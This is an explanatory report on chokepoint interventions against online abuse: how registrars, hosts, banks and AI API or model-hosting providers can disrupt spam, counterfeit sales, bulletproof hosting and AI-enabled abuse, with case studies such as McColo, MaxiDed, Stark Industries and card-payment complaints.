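# Chokepoint Interventions Against AI Misuse: What Cloud, API and Model-Hosting Providers Can Stop

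## What a chokepoint is and how disruption is measured

A chokepoint intervention tries to stop online abuse by cutting off a service that the abuser gets from someone else. The supplier may be a web host, a registrar (a company that sells domain names and can suspend them), a bank that accepts card payments or, more recently, a company that runs AI models for paying customers. These suppliers are called intermediaries, meaning that abusers need their services but the suppliers do not commit the abuse themselves. An intermediary's service is a chokepoint only if many abusers share it and replacing it is slow or costly. Most services do not qualify. For example, a spammer who loses a domain name can buy another for a few dollars and can automate the purchase.

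### Why anyone targets suppliers

The usual way to deter wrongdoing is to punish the wrongdoer, but this often fails online because abusers are numerous, they hide their identities, and many live outside the jurisdiction of their victims' police. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) gives the example of the No Electronic Theft Act, a 1997 American law that made it a crime to share copyrighted works over networks even without seeking a profit. Spending on enforcement did not rise accordingly, and copying never fell back to its level before computer networks.

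Suppliers are fewer and easier to find than the criminals they supply. Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, trace what a seller of fake handbags needs in order to advertise on Twitter. The seller buys fake accounts in bulk from a specialist, who pays for disguised internet connections, phone numbers that can receive verification codes, and people to solve CAPTCHAs. The seller also needs a domain name, a host, a business that takes the orders, a way to process card payments and a factory. Losing any one of these can stop the sale. Thomas and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many criminals buy their inputs this way, and those who do everything themselves are harder for researchers to see.

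Lawyers had worked out this logic before the web existed. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) examined when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers but who fail to disrupt misconduct when they could do so by withholding their cooperation, such as the accountants of a fraudulent firm. He called this gatekeeper liability. He thought it was justified only when ordinary penalties cannot deter serious misconduct, gatekeepers lack sufficient motives of their own to prevent it, they can prevent it reliably whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has, and they can detect it at reasonable cost. He also considered the burden on innocent customers.

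Zittrain applies Kraakman's three gatekeeper roles to internet companies. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer refuses to deal with people who look bad on some simple test, and a chaperone watches over a client through a long relationship. An AI company that closes an account after a complaint acts as a bouncer. If it examines a customer's requests over months, it comes closer to a chaperone, which costs more and is more intrusive.

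Tusikov's *Chokepoints* (2016) describes eight agreements, made between 2010 and 2013, through which governments put this logic into practice. Under them, advertising, domain-name, marketplace, payment and search companies policed websites that sold counterfeit goods. The agreements were voluntary in name only. Bannerman (2019), reviewing the book, recounts that British payment firms overcame their reluctance after the City of London Police threatened them with money-laundering charges. No court supervised the cut-offs that followed, and some enforcement affected legitimate sites.

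### Four conditions for leverage

A cut-off is likely to disrupt abuse for long if abusers have few suppliers to choose from, switching is hard, and the supplier can recognise the abuse and has a reason to act. These conditions overlap with Kraakman's criteria and with the tests that Clayton, Moore and Christin drew up in *Concentrating Correctly on Cybercrime Concentration* (2015) after reviewing a decade of cybercrime research.

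Researchers often find that abusers cluster around a few suppliers, but these clusters may not be real. Clayton and colleagues give the example of PhishTank, a public list of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). It held about 40% of all phishing addresses but all of those that imitated PayPal, so counts based on it would exaggerate how much phishers favour PayPal. Clusters can also result from earlier enforcement, when careful hosts remove abusers and the abusers become concentrated at careless hosts without having sought them out.

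Even a real cluster may exist only because one supplier is convenient. If many spammers use one registrar because it is cheap, its refusal raises their costs slightly and scatters them among its competitors, where investigators have more trouble following them. A supplier has leverage only if abusers face a switching cost, meaning the money, time and business they lose by moving to another. Payments are the usual example. In one study that Clayton and colleagues review, three banks handled 95% of the payments for spam-advertised goods. *Revenue Chokepoints*, a chapter of Tusikov's book, attributes the power of Visa, MasterCard and PayPal to market shares that leave a banned merchant with few alternatives.

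*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites an audit of 85 nudify services, websites that use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. These services are concentrated on two providers, but whether that makes the providers a chokepoint depends on how easily the sites could move to smaller ones.

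The supplier must also be able to tell abuse from ordinary use without spending too much or harming too many legitimate users. A host that opens a phishing page can see that it imitates a bank's login page. An online marketplace cannot reliably tell a counterfeit bag from a genuine one by its listing, so it removes some honest sellers. AI companies face a similar problem because a polite email asking a customer to settle an invoice reads the same whether a clerk or a fraudster asked the model to write it.

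An organisation that can stop abuse does not necessarily have a reason to. Registrars lose nothing when someone registers a misspelt version of a famous domain name to catch stray visitors, so they have little reason to spend money on preventing it. The law could give them one, but *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) observes that technology platforms almost entirely escape liability for the bad actors who use them, partly because courts and legislatures assumed that market incentives would be enough. Police have incentive problems too. Where promotion depends on the number of cases solved, an officer may gain more from closing many small sites than from pursuing the one payment processor behind them.

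### The break-even rule

For abuse committed for money, the effect of a cut-off depends on whether the operation can still make a profit. An operation is worth starting only if p × L > S, where p is its profit per day, L is the expected number of days before removal and S is its setup cost.

Suppose a scam website costs $60 to set up and then makes $20 a day, so the operator breaks even after three days. The operator loses $40 if the host removes the site after one day, but makes a $40 profit if removal takes five days.

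Because L is an average, removing some sites quickly may not make the operation unprofitable. Suppose the host removes half of these sites after one day and the other half after ten. Each site removed after one day loses $40 and each site removed after ten makes $140, so an operator running many of them still makes an average of $50 per site.

The second site usually costs less than the first because the operator keeps the text, the code and the customer list. If those accounted for $50 of the original $60, a replacement costs $10 and earns that back in half a day, so the switching cost matters more than the original outlay. An intervention can work by shortening L or by forcing the operator to pay for something expensive again.

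*Empirically Characterizing Domain Abuse and the Revenue Impact of Blacklisting* (Chachra, McCoy and colleagues, 2014) used leaked sales records from SpamIt, a network that paid spammers commission for selling counterfeit drugs. It compared the time of each sale with the time the domain was added to a popular blacklist, which mail services use to identify spam. Most domains were listed within 48 hours. Before listing, the average domain had already brought in $21, and replacing it cost between 10 cents and $10. After listing, the average domain took a further $147, because some customers looked for the emails in their junk folders. These are sales figures, and the spammer kept only a commission, so the margin was narrower than they suggest. Even so, when domains cost close to 10 cents, faster blacklisting alone was unlikely to make the business unprofitable.

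The rule applies much less to people who are not motivated by money. Someone who makes a sexual image of an acquaintance out of malice has no daily profit to lose, and the main obstacle is the effort of finding another tool.

### Measuring an effect

To show that an intervention worked, a researcher needs a series of measurements that starts well before the cut-off and continues well after it. A comparison group of similar abuse that the intervention did not affect helps rule out other causes. The researcher also has to check for displacement, which is abuse that moves to another supplier, place or method instead of stopping. The last measure is recovery time, which is how long the abuse takes to return to its old level, if it does.

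Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, did all of this for a Chinese policy change. In December 2009, the registry for .cn addresses began requiring identity documents from buyers, and prices rose. They tracked new spam domains from November to the following March, using .com, .net and .org for comparison. Spam registrations under those endings held steady while the .cn ones nearly vanished, so a general lull in spam could not explain the fall. But from about mid-January, registrations under Russia's .ru climbed to the old .cn level, and the total volume of spam did not change. Measuring .cn alone would therefore have made the policy look like a success against spam.

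The measured effect can also depend on what the researcher counts. New .cn registrations stopped almost at once, but .cn addresses kept appearing in spam for about six more weeks, apparently while spammers used up the ones they already had. Much of the fall in registrations also came before the announcement, and Liu and colleagues suspect that some spammers had inside knowledge. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after the announcement would therefore have understated the effect on .cn.

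An intervention that displaces abusers can still achieve something if they pay more or reach fewer people after moving. But they may also end up better protected. After the takedown (enforced removal) of Silk Road, an anonymous online drug market, copycats took its place, and Clayton and colleagues judge that this left a richer and more robust set of markets.

Companies more often publish the number of accounts or sites they have removed, which measures their own activity. If an operator opens a new account after every ban, each further ban adds to the total, so a policy that deters no one can produce a larger count than one that works. The count also omits whatever the company missed, which may matter most. The blacklist in the SpamIt study caught 88% of some 40,000 domains, but the 12% it missed earned 62% of the revenue, about $1,900 per domain. Sales, victims' losses or the number of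 people a scam reached would come closer to measuring harm. Outsiders seldom have such data, and Chachra and colleagues had them only because of the leak.

### The suppliers behind AI-enabled abuse

The two basic ways to use an AI model give suppliers very different amounts of control. The first is an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. *Who Owns This Agent* (2026) explains that the customer controls the instructions, the tools and the surrounding software, but every call to the model passes through the provider, which logs it against an account. Criminals accept this exposure because APIs are easy to use and offer the strongest models. The provider can filter requests, refuse to answer and restrict accounts.

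The alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Running one locally removes the account controls, as *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) notes, and leaves compliance with licences and the law to whoever runs it. But many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which can close their accounts, so control depends on whose computer runs the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly concludes that controls a platform applies from outside can survive even when further training strips out the safeguards inside a model.

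Several other suppliers stand between the company that trains a model and the company that collects an abuser's revenue. The table shows what they usually see of a customer.

| Supplier | What abusers get | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text, images or code through an API | Requests, responses, account and payment details | Use of the output; any use of an open-weight model on other people's computers |
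| API reseller, which sells access to another company's model through accounts or keys it controls, often without permission | Access without an account at the developer | Its own customers and the requests it passes on | Use of the output |
| Cloud provider | Servers, storage and website delivery | Billing identity, usage, network traffic, public pages | Work inside a rented server, unless it also runs the model |
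| Model-hosting site | Models and LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a model, for example to one person's face | Files, descriptions, sample images, uploaders, download counts | Use after download |
| GPU rental company | Time on the chips that run AI models | Who pays, for how many chips and how long | What the chips compute |
| Sign-in provider | A ready-made login button | Which sites use the button and who logs in | What users do once inside |
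| App store | Distribution to phones | The app, its listing, its reviews and its developer's account | What the app's own servers produce |
| Payment company | Card or wallet payments | The merchant's stated business, amounts and disputes | The product, unless someone makes a test purchase |

Resellers make it harder for developers to identify users, because developers see the reseller's account and not the person behind it. Volume also makes identity checks difficult. Ansari points out that proposals for checking cloud customers were designed for a few large firms booking long training runs, whereas API traffic consists of huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. Inspecting each request also intrudes on privacy far more than recording who rented a cluster of chips.

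It can be hard even to establish who supplies whom. Ding and colleagues know of no study linking nudify services to the models they run on, because the services advertise AI without naming the model. A single supplier may also offer several routes to the same model. In January 2026, after the Grok chatbot produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children, the social network X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers. Journalists found that free users could still reach the model through Grok's website, its mobile app and other parts of X.

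## Spam: cutting off hosts and domain registrations

In 2008 criminals sent most spam through botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected and controlled remotely through command servers. Nobody could clean up more than a million infected machines across the world, but there were few command servers, and each needed a hosting provider.

### McColo

McColo was a hosting company in San Jose, California. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that its customers hosted child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and the command servers of six major botnets, and that complaints to the company achieved nothing. Three of the six (Srizbi, Mega-D and Rustock) were among the world's most prolific spam botnets, according to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*.

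Like any small host, McColo depended on larger networks to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Its two upstream providers were Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Brian Krebs of the Washington Post spent four months gathering evidence from security companies and then took it to both providers, as Claburn (2008) recounts in *Spam Volume Drops When ISPs Terminate McColo*. The providers cut McColo off on 11 November 2008.

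Spam fell within hours. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reports that IronPort, a mail security firm, saw a drop of more than 40%. Claburn reports a fall of 60%, from 30.1 spam messages a second in the previous month to 11.9 in the day after the cut-off. The estimates probably differ because each company measured the mail reaching its own customers.

The computers were still infected, however. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2008) predicted that they would be sending spam again within a week. McColo briefly came back online on 15 November, and Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, recorded bots sending spam again. Botnet operators who could not reach their old machines had to infect new ones with software that got its commands from somewhere other than McColo.

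This took them weeks or months. By 7 February 2009, Hines had reported in *So Long McColo Lows, Oh Well* that the effect had not lasted. Later that year, *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* found that spam had returned to its old volume, although 87% of the regions that sent it had seen some reduction.

If spam fell by 60% and then climbed back in a straight line over three months, the drop prevented roughly 27 days' worth of spam at the usual volume. That is a good result for two companies each dropping one customer. But Spamhaus expected a wave of malicious mail and hacked websites as the gangs rebuilt their botnets, and assumed that the cutoff had harmed any police investigations of McColo's customers.

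Whether people noticed the drop depended on how their provider filtered mail. Clayton examined seven weeks of mail arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider threw out some spam with simple tests, such as checking whether the sending computer should have been sending mail directly. It passed the rest to a filter that examined the content, which took more computation. If McColo's botnets had sent only spam that the simple tests caught, their disappearance would have saved the provider some work but changed little for its customers.

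Before the shutdown, the tests that needed little computing caught between 32% and 56% of each day's spam. Afterwards they caught a steadier 43%, near the middle of the old range, so the spam that passed these tests must have fallen too. But for some customers the provider also rejected mail sent to addresses that did not exist, and these rejections fell from up to 900,000 a day to about 50,000. Rejections based on blacklists of known senders also fell by more than spam as a whole. Blacklists had already been stopping much of the spam that disappeared, so people whose provider relied on them alone would have noticed less improvement than the headlines suggested. This is an inference from mail arriving at the provider, as Clayton had no count of what reached inboxes.

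McColo met more of the conditions for leverage than most targets do. The botnets had clustered at one host and the abuse was easy to recognise. McColo was unwilling to act, and Spamhaus had complained about it for years without result, but McColo's upstream providers acted once a newspaper was asking questions. The case did not meet the condition that switching hosts be difficult enough. Moving was hard for a while because the bots were set up to contact McColo's addresses, but the operators had to solve that problem only once.

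### Making domain names expensive

Most spam also needs a domain name for its links. The Chinese registry's new rules of December 2009 were a test of whether a higher price would deter spammers. For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn name had cost one yuan (10 to 15 US cents). Afterwards, Liu and colleagues report, the lowest advertised price was 69 yuan (about $10).

The average SpamIt domain brought in only $21 of sales before it was blacklisted, so $10 is a lot for a spammer to pay for one. If every registry had charged $10, many domains would have lost money. But only one registry had raised its price, and the spammers moved to .ru, the next cheapest. Liu and colleagues think a higher minimum price worldwide would probably hold spammers back, though it would also raise the price for everyone else who buys a domain.

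Some spammers avoided new domains by linking to free web hosting services. Softpedia's *Drop in CN Spam after NIC Changes Registration Policy* reported that these links became 25% more common in spam between 14 and 17 December. By the following August, a third of the distinct domains that the security firm M86 saw in spam were Russian, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*.

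The rules failed against spam because spammers could switch to other domain endings, of which there were then about 250 for countries and 20 general ones. The policy may still have been worthwhile for China, because many foreign networks had begun to block any mail that contained a .cn link (Spamhaus, 2009), which presumably hurt honest Chinese businesses. But the rules also restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign registrars, most of whom had nothing to do with spam.

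### A single registrar acts

A registrar can also suspend domains it knows to be abusive, without changing its prices. In September 2010 eNom, a registrar with about 8% of the world market, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Critics had long accused eNom of ignoring complaints.

To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues visited websites linked in spam and identified 14,286 .com domains that led to online pharmacies between 20 September and 31 October. Only 1,223 of these, or 9%, were registered through eNom. By the end of January, eNom had suspended 825 of them and another 57 had dropped out of the .com directory, so about 72% of the eNom domains were gone.

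The agreement did not cause all of these disappearances, since 47% of pharmacy domains at other registrars also disappeared from the directory before they were due to expire. The difference of 25 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of eNom's policy, but it is still crude because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Most of the suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers finished collecting the spam. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study of one botnet, Storm, in which the average spam domain was in use for less than six days. Many of eNom's suspensions therefore probably came after spammers had stopped using the domains. Owners could also move domains they valued to other registrars. They moved 151, of which 100 went to a single competitor, Realtime, over three days in October. All 100 belonged to one pharmacy sales network,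 RX-Promotion, which seems to have anticipated the suspensions.

Even if eNom had suspended every one of these domains registered with it, 91% of them would have been unaffected, and spammers could choose among roughly a thousand accredited registrars. Suspensions caused some losses, because most owners abandoned their domains instead of transferring them. But registrars would have had to act together and within days to reduce the amount of spam.

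### Bulletproof hosting

Bulletproof hosting companies promise their customers that they will ignore abuse complaints. Early sellers, such as McColo, ran their own networks. This made them easy to find, because an unusually large share of the traffic from their addresses was malicious, and let an upstream provider disconnect all their customers at once. Later sellers avoided both problems by renting servers from ordinary hosting companies and reselling them.

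The best evidence on how this works comes from MaxiDed, a seller that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed its seized database, which covered more than seven years of orders, prices and payments. The paper checked these records against a police wiretap that ran for over two years.

MaxiDed was a marketplace with no network of its own. A merchant would copy a server offer from an ordinary host's website, add a markup and list it on MaxiDed, ticking boxes for the kinds of abuse allowed. The merchant rented the server only after the buyer had paid MaxiDed, which kept 20% of the price. The buyer did not know about the merchant, and the host did not know about MaxiDed.

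Between them the merchants used 394 ordinary hosts. Half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold came from just 15 of these, but the two biggest merchants had only five of the 15 in common, and neither seems to have depended on any particular host. The hosts would also have struggled to tell that their servers were being resold through MaxiDed. Noroozian and colleagues checked the public ownership records for a sample of the servers' addresses. Only 24% showed that the host had passed the address on to another customer, and none named MaxiDed.

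One might expect criminals to pay heavily for this service. In fact the median virtual server cost $35 a month with abuse allowed and $25 without, and the median dedicated machine cost $146 against $95. Prices rose with the risk of complaints, as the figures from Noroozian and colleagues show:

| Riskiest use that the seller allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Servers that the host shut down early | Median days lost when it did |
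|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| VPNs and file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Link spam, gambling, counterfeit drugs | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
| Scanning the internet for vulnerable computers | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the source of traffic, mostly for DDoS attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

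MaxiDed gave no refunds, so customers bore the loss when a host shut down a server early. To limit it, they rented for shorter periods when they planned something riskier. In the riskiest group, six lost days at $174 a month come to about $34. Hosts shut down only 19% of these servers early, so the average loss was roughly $6 or $7 per rental. Customers might also face extra charges. In one exchange, MaxiDed asked for $300 to switch a server back on after complaints. Even with such charges, takedowns at this rate were a minor business expense.

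MaxiDed made surprisingly little money. It took in $3.4 million over the whole period, had about $280,000 left before paying for staff and offices, and lost money in its last two years. Only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant offers that merchants listed ever sold, and this oversupply kept prices down. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable.

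That conclusion needs some caution, because the owners might have kept MaxiDed running at a loss to supply servers to DepFile, their more profitable business. DepFile was a file-sharing site and a major hub for child sexual abuse material, and it made them about $4.4 million. It rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid the roughly $400,000 it owed.

MaxiDed's suppliers did not meet two of the four conditions, because there were hundreds of them and they could not recognise the abuse. Payments were a more promising target until MaxiDed added cryptocurrencies. The remaining target was the marketplace itself, and closing it took a long police investigation in two countries. The merchants could presumably sell their stock elsewhere.

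### Sanctions on hosts

Governments have recently tried sanctions, which are quicker. Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a named host, so its upstream networks, data centres and banks have a strong reason to drop it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host (US Treasury, *United States, Australia, and the United Kingdom Jointly Sanction Key Infrastructure*, 2025). Several more hosts were sanctioned over the next eighteen months.

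The best-documented case is Stark Industries, which two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, set up in Britain two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pro-Russian groups used its servers to attack European targets. The European Union sanctioned the company and both brothers on 20 May 2025, but by then much of the business had changed hands.

Stark could do so because it controlled its own blocks of internet addresses, which a host can transfer to another company in the regional registry's records while its servers keep running. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reports that most of Stark's Russian blocks went to a new Moscow company, UFO Hosting, on 13 April. On 8 May journalists published a leaked list of planned sanctions, and within eight days Stark's main network was registered to a new Moldovan company. Nine days after the sanctions the business reappeared as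 THE.Hosting, under a Dutch firm called WorkTitans that presented itself as a recruitment agency. Recorded Future saw no significant or lasting disruption.

The sanctions had a delayed effect. They had not covered MIRhosting, the Dutch company that still connected Stark's network to the internet. But on 18 May 2026 Dutch investigators arrested the men behind MIRhosting and WorkTitans on suspicion of making resources available to sanctioned parties, and seized more than 800 servers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). THE.Hosting told affected customers that their data was permanently lost, a much greater disruption than a change of name. MIRhosting's founder, Andrey Nesterenko, denies evading sanctions and says that the equipment and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions existed.

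Even this did not shut the network down. ELLIO, a security company that runs decoy computers to attract attackers, had been recording scans from THE.Hosting's addresses for months. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* counts 20 attacking addresses on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after, which was about the normal rate. About a third of the address ranges ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had gone offline by 26 May, and none of these had reappeared on another network. That suggests the network did lose capacity, though eight days is a short time to judge by. ELLIO also thinks some of the scanning came from a separate customer, so it is weak evidence about the attacks that prompted the sanctions.

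The United States sanctioned Aeza, a Russian host, in July 2025. In November the US Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, which it called a front company for Aeza (Associated Press, *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations*, 2025). Britain and Australia sanctioned Aeza too, but the European Union had not done so by December, so European suppliers were still free to serve it. *From Darknet to Disinfo* (Vejnbender, 2025) found Aeza still in business that month. Aeza has said that it complies with the law.

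In both cases the host was a willing supplier with strong reasons to stay open, and the sanctions did not cover enough of the companies it relied on. Renaming the business was also easy. Giving up its IP addresses does a host much more harm, because its customers must then reconfigure their servers and may lose their data. Recorded Future therefore points to the European address registry, RIPE NCC, whose records Stark had to change each time it moved.

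The November 2025 sanctions also covered Media Land, the company of Alexander Volosovik, who had sold bulletproof hosting for years under the name yalishanda. His service failed only in late April 2026, around the time a Moscow court placed him under house arrest in a separate fraud case. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerges* (2026) tracked 2,240 of his customers' domains that had been active before the failure. In June, 1,439 were still active, including 1,156 on equipment that Intel 471 linked to him. About a third were inactive, but many of these were probably phishing domains, which seldom last long anyway, and Intel 471 gives no comparison group.

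Customers who left had many other providers to choose from. Cloudflare, a mainstream American company, took on 84 of the domains, more than any other provider. One of Volosovik's alleged former resellers, known as reming, opened a competing service that charged the same price, $80 per domain, and promised better reliability.

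## Spam-advertised pills and software: cutting off card payments

The shops that spammers advertised could replace a domain name or a server within hours, but their customers nearly always paid by card, and a lost account for accepting card payments could take weeks to replace. From late 2011, owners of drug and software brands targeted these accounts. This nearly shut down the trade in pirated software, at least for a time. Selling pills became harder and less profitable, but many of the sellers found new banks.

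### How the business worked

By 2010, spammers seldom ran the online shops they advertised. They worked as affiliates, independent advertisers who usually took 30 to 40% of each sale they brought in. An affiliate programme designed the shop's websites, took payments, dealt with customers and had a supplier post the goods.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed one such sale from start to finish. In October 2010 a botnet called Grum sent an email advertising Viagra. The email linked to a nine-day-old Russian domain, which led to a shop hosted in Brazil and a checkout page hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and ten days later the tablets arrived from Chennai in India.

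Most customers received their goods. Of the 56 purchases that Levchenko and colleagues paid for in full, 49 arrived. In the leaked sales records that McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed in *PharmaLeaks*, repeat orders brought in 27% of revenue at GlavMed, a large pharmacy programme, and 38% at its sister programme SpamIt. These programmes needed a payment system that worked month after month, whereas a fraudster who sends nothing can take one batch of payments and disappear.

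### Why a bank is harder to replace than a domain

A shop that takes cards needs a merchant account at an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the shop's behalf and is responsible for the shop to the card network. When a customer enters a card number, the acquiring bank uses Visa's or MasterCard's network to ask the customer's own bank to approve the payment. If the customer later disputes the charge and the shop has disappeared, the acquiring bank bears the cost.

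Banks are therefore wary of merchants in trades with many disputes or fines, such as online pharmacies. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that many banks refuse them altogether. A company that accepts them might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. It also commonly holds back a tenth of the merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A merchant that loses its account may never get that money back, and finding another bank can take weeks. Even middlemen who lend out their own accounts wanted at least five days to set one up.

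To find out how many banks the spam trade relied on, Levchenko and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010. They traced the links selling pills, replica luxury goods and software to 45 affiliate programmes, then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of these, and the company that had issued the researchers' cards identified the acquiring bank for each. The payments went to 13 banks, and three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind 95% of the spam for these goods.

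Registrars and hosts were concentrated too, though less so:

| Supplier | Largest one found | Alternatives | Cost of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | NauNet (Russia), almost 40% of domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 per domain in bulk |
| Web host | Evolva Telecom (Romania), just over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosts and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month |
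| Acquiring bank | Azerigazbank (Azerbaijan), over 60% of payments | The few banks that knowingly accept high-risk merchants | Days or weeks, plus any money held back |

The figure of three banks covers only three months, and the programmes soon changed banks. In February 2011 the Latvian bank, DnB Nord Banka, closed nearly all of its accounts of this kind. Around the same time, six large pharmacy programmes left Azerigazbank together for another bank in the same city. In two years of test purchases, McCoy and colleagues found 30 acquiring banks, though the programmes seem to have only tried out five of them. Sellers thus had more choice than the first study suggested, but the other 25 banks are still a small number to watch.

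Some people doubted from the start that cutting off payments would be decisive. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that spammers had often recovered from major setbacks, and that much spam did not sell anything directly. Closing merchant accounts cannot stop emails that carry viruses or ask for passwords.

### What a lost account costs

The pharmacy programmes had large sales but thin margins. The records in *PharmaLeaks* cover more than $170 million of orders and suggest that a successful programme kept 10 to 20% of its revenue. The most detailed accounts come from RX-Promotion, which took in $7.8 million between March and September 2010. Of every $100 in sales, $38 went to affiliates, $18 to suppliers, $13 to payment processors and $15 to other costs, leaving about $16.

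A programme with RX-Promotion's average figures would have sales of $1.1 million a month and keep about $320,000 after commissions, goods and processing fees. Staff, servers, marketing and other overheads would take $140,000 of that, leaving a profit of about $180,000.

If the bank closes a merchant account that handles half of the programme's sales, the programme has only $160,000 a month left after direct costs. Its overheads stay the same, so its monthly profit falls to $20,000. Over 12 weeks, it loses about $440,000 in profit. If the bank also keeps a tenth of the account's last six months of sales, the programme loses another $330,000. The total is more than four months' normal profit, whereas replacing a blacklisted domain cost SpamIt's spammers $10 at most.

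Something similar happened to RX-Promotion, which, unlike its main rivals, sold controlled drugs such as oxycodone. These brought in 48% of its revenue while it could take cards for them. On 10 May 2010 an Icelandic bank closed the accounts for these drugs after a complaint from Visa. RX-Promotion's payment processor had no working replacements until 2 August, 84 days later, when it opened accounts at banks in Azerbaijan. Meanwhile RX-Promotion paid large fines. The average commission it paid affiliates also rose, because controlled drugs carried lower commissions than its other products.

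RX-Promotion made a loss in at least one month of the gap. But in September it kept more than 30% of its revenue, its best result of the period, and it made $1.3 million over the seven months. A programme could evidently survive losing an important account for 12 weeks if nobody targeted the replacement.

### How a complaint closes an account

Levchenko and colleagues doubted that anyone could persuade the acquiring banks quickly enough. They proposed that American banks refuse payments to certain kinds of online merchant with accounts at the banks identified by test purchases, as they already refused some gambling transactions. The card networks and brand owners instead put pressure on the acquiring banks, which had looked like the slower route.

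In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. It also required any bank taking on new high-risk online merchants to have at least $100 million in equity capital. The big payment companies and brand owners agreed on a common complaints procedure the same year, with encouragement from the White House. Bridy (2015), in *Internet Payment Blockades*, describes how it works under the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition (IACC), a trade group that runs it:

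1. The brand owner reports a website to the IACC, with evidence that it owns the trademark and that the site sells infringing goods and takes cards.
2. The IACC tries to buy something with a card set to be declined. The attempt leaves a record that helps the card network find the merchant account and its bank.
3. The network sends the complaint to the acquiring bank, which investigates. The merchant has to produce credible evidence that its sales are lawful.
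4. If the merchant cannot do so, it must stop the sales. If it carries on, the bank must suspend or end its card service for American customers. In practice, the IACC says, closure is the usual result.

The acquiring bank may contest a complaint it thinks is mistaken. If it neither contests the complaint nor stops the sales, the network can impose rising fines and eventually bar it from opening merchant accounts.

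Banks pass the fines on to merchants where they can. Krebs on Security (2012) quotes the manager of a pharmacy programme telling a Russian-language forum that Visa had begun fining merchants $25,000 for every domain that offered Viagra, Cialis or similar brands. The manager said every sizeable programme had paid hundreds of thousands of dollars. The manager was explaining to affiliates why their orders kept failing and so had a motive to blame Visa, but the account fits the timing of the complaints.

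This procedure gives banks a reason to act and an easy way to recognise the abuse. A bank's own records might show a cosmetics merchant, but a test purchase links the account to a website selling pills. The purchase costs a few tens of dollars at most.

### What happened to the sellers

McCoy and colleagues tracked 40 programmes, 25 selling pills and 15 selling pirated software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders with Visa cards, and 429 went through. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints that brand owners made from November 2011 onwards. In all but a few cases, the programme stopped using the account within 30 days of the complaint.

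They then checked what happened to the next order from the same programme. The table groups their results by whether a brand owner had complained about the account that went out of use.

| Next order | Pills, no complaint (141 accounts) | Pills, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Paid through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
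| No further successful order | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced sellers to change banks, but they did not make pill programmes more likely to stop taking orders altogether. Software programmes were about twice as likely to stop after a complaint, though this rests on six accounts out of 16. Brand owners also did not choose their targets at random, so the accounts they complained about may have differed from the rest in other ways.

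In November 2011 PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy programme, had one bank account in Mauritius and one in Georgia. It lost both after brand owners complained. It opened a new account at each bank, lost those after more complaints, and then moved to the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

The software campaign did more damage because one large software company complained about every programme selling pirated software, and complained again whenever a programme found a new account. Even a bank that specialised in risky merchants had little to gain from a customer who would bring another complaint within weeks. In late November a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A forum member soon reported that all the pirated software programmes had closed.

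That was a slight exaggeration. Two programmes kept their banks by removing the company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other firms' software. Only a trademark's owner could complain about its misuse, and the other firms had not organised to do so. A Baltic banking crisis also contributed to the disruption. At about the same time as the complaints, it hit Latvijas Krajbanka, one of four banks that had served most of the software programmes.

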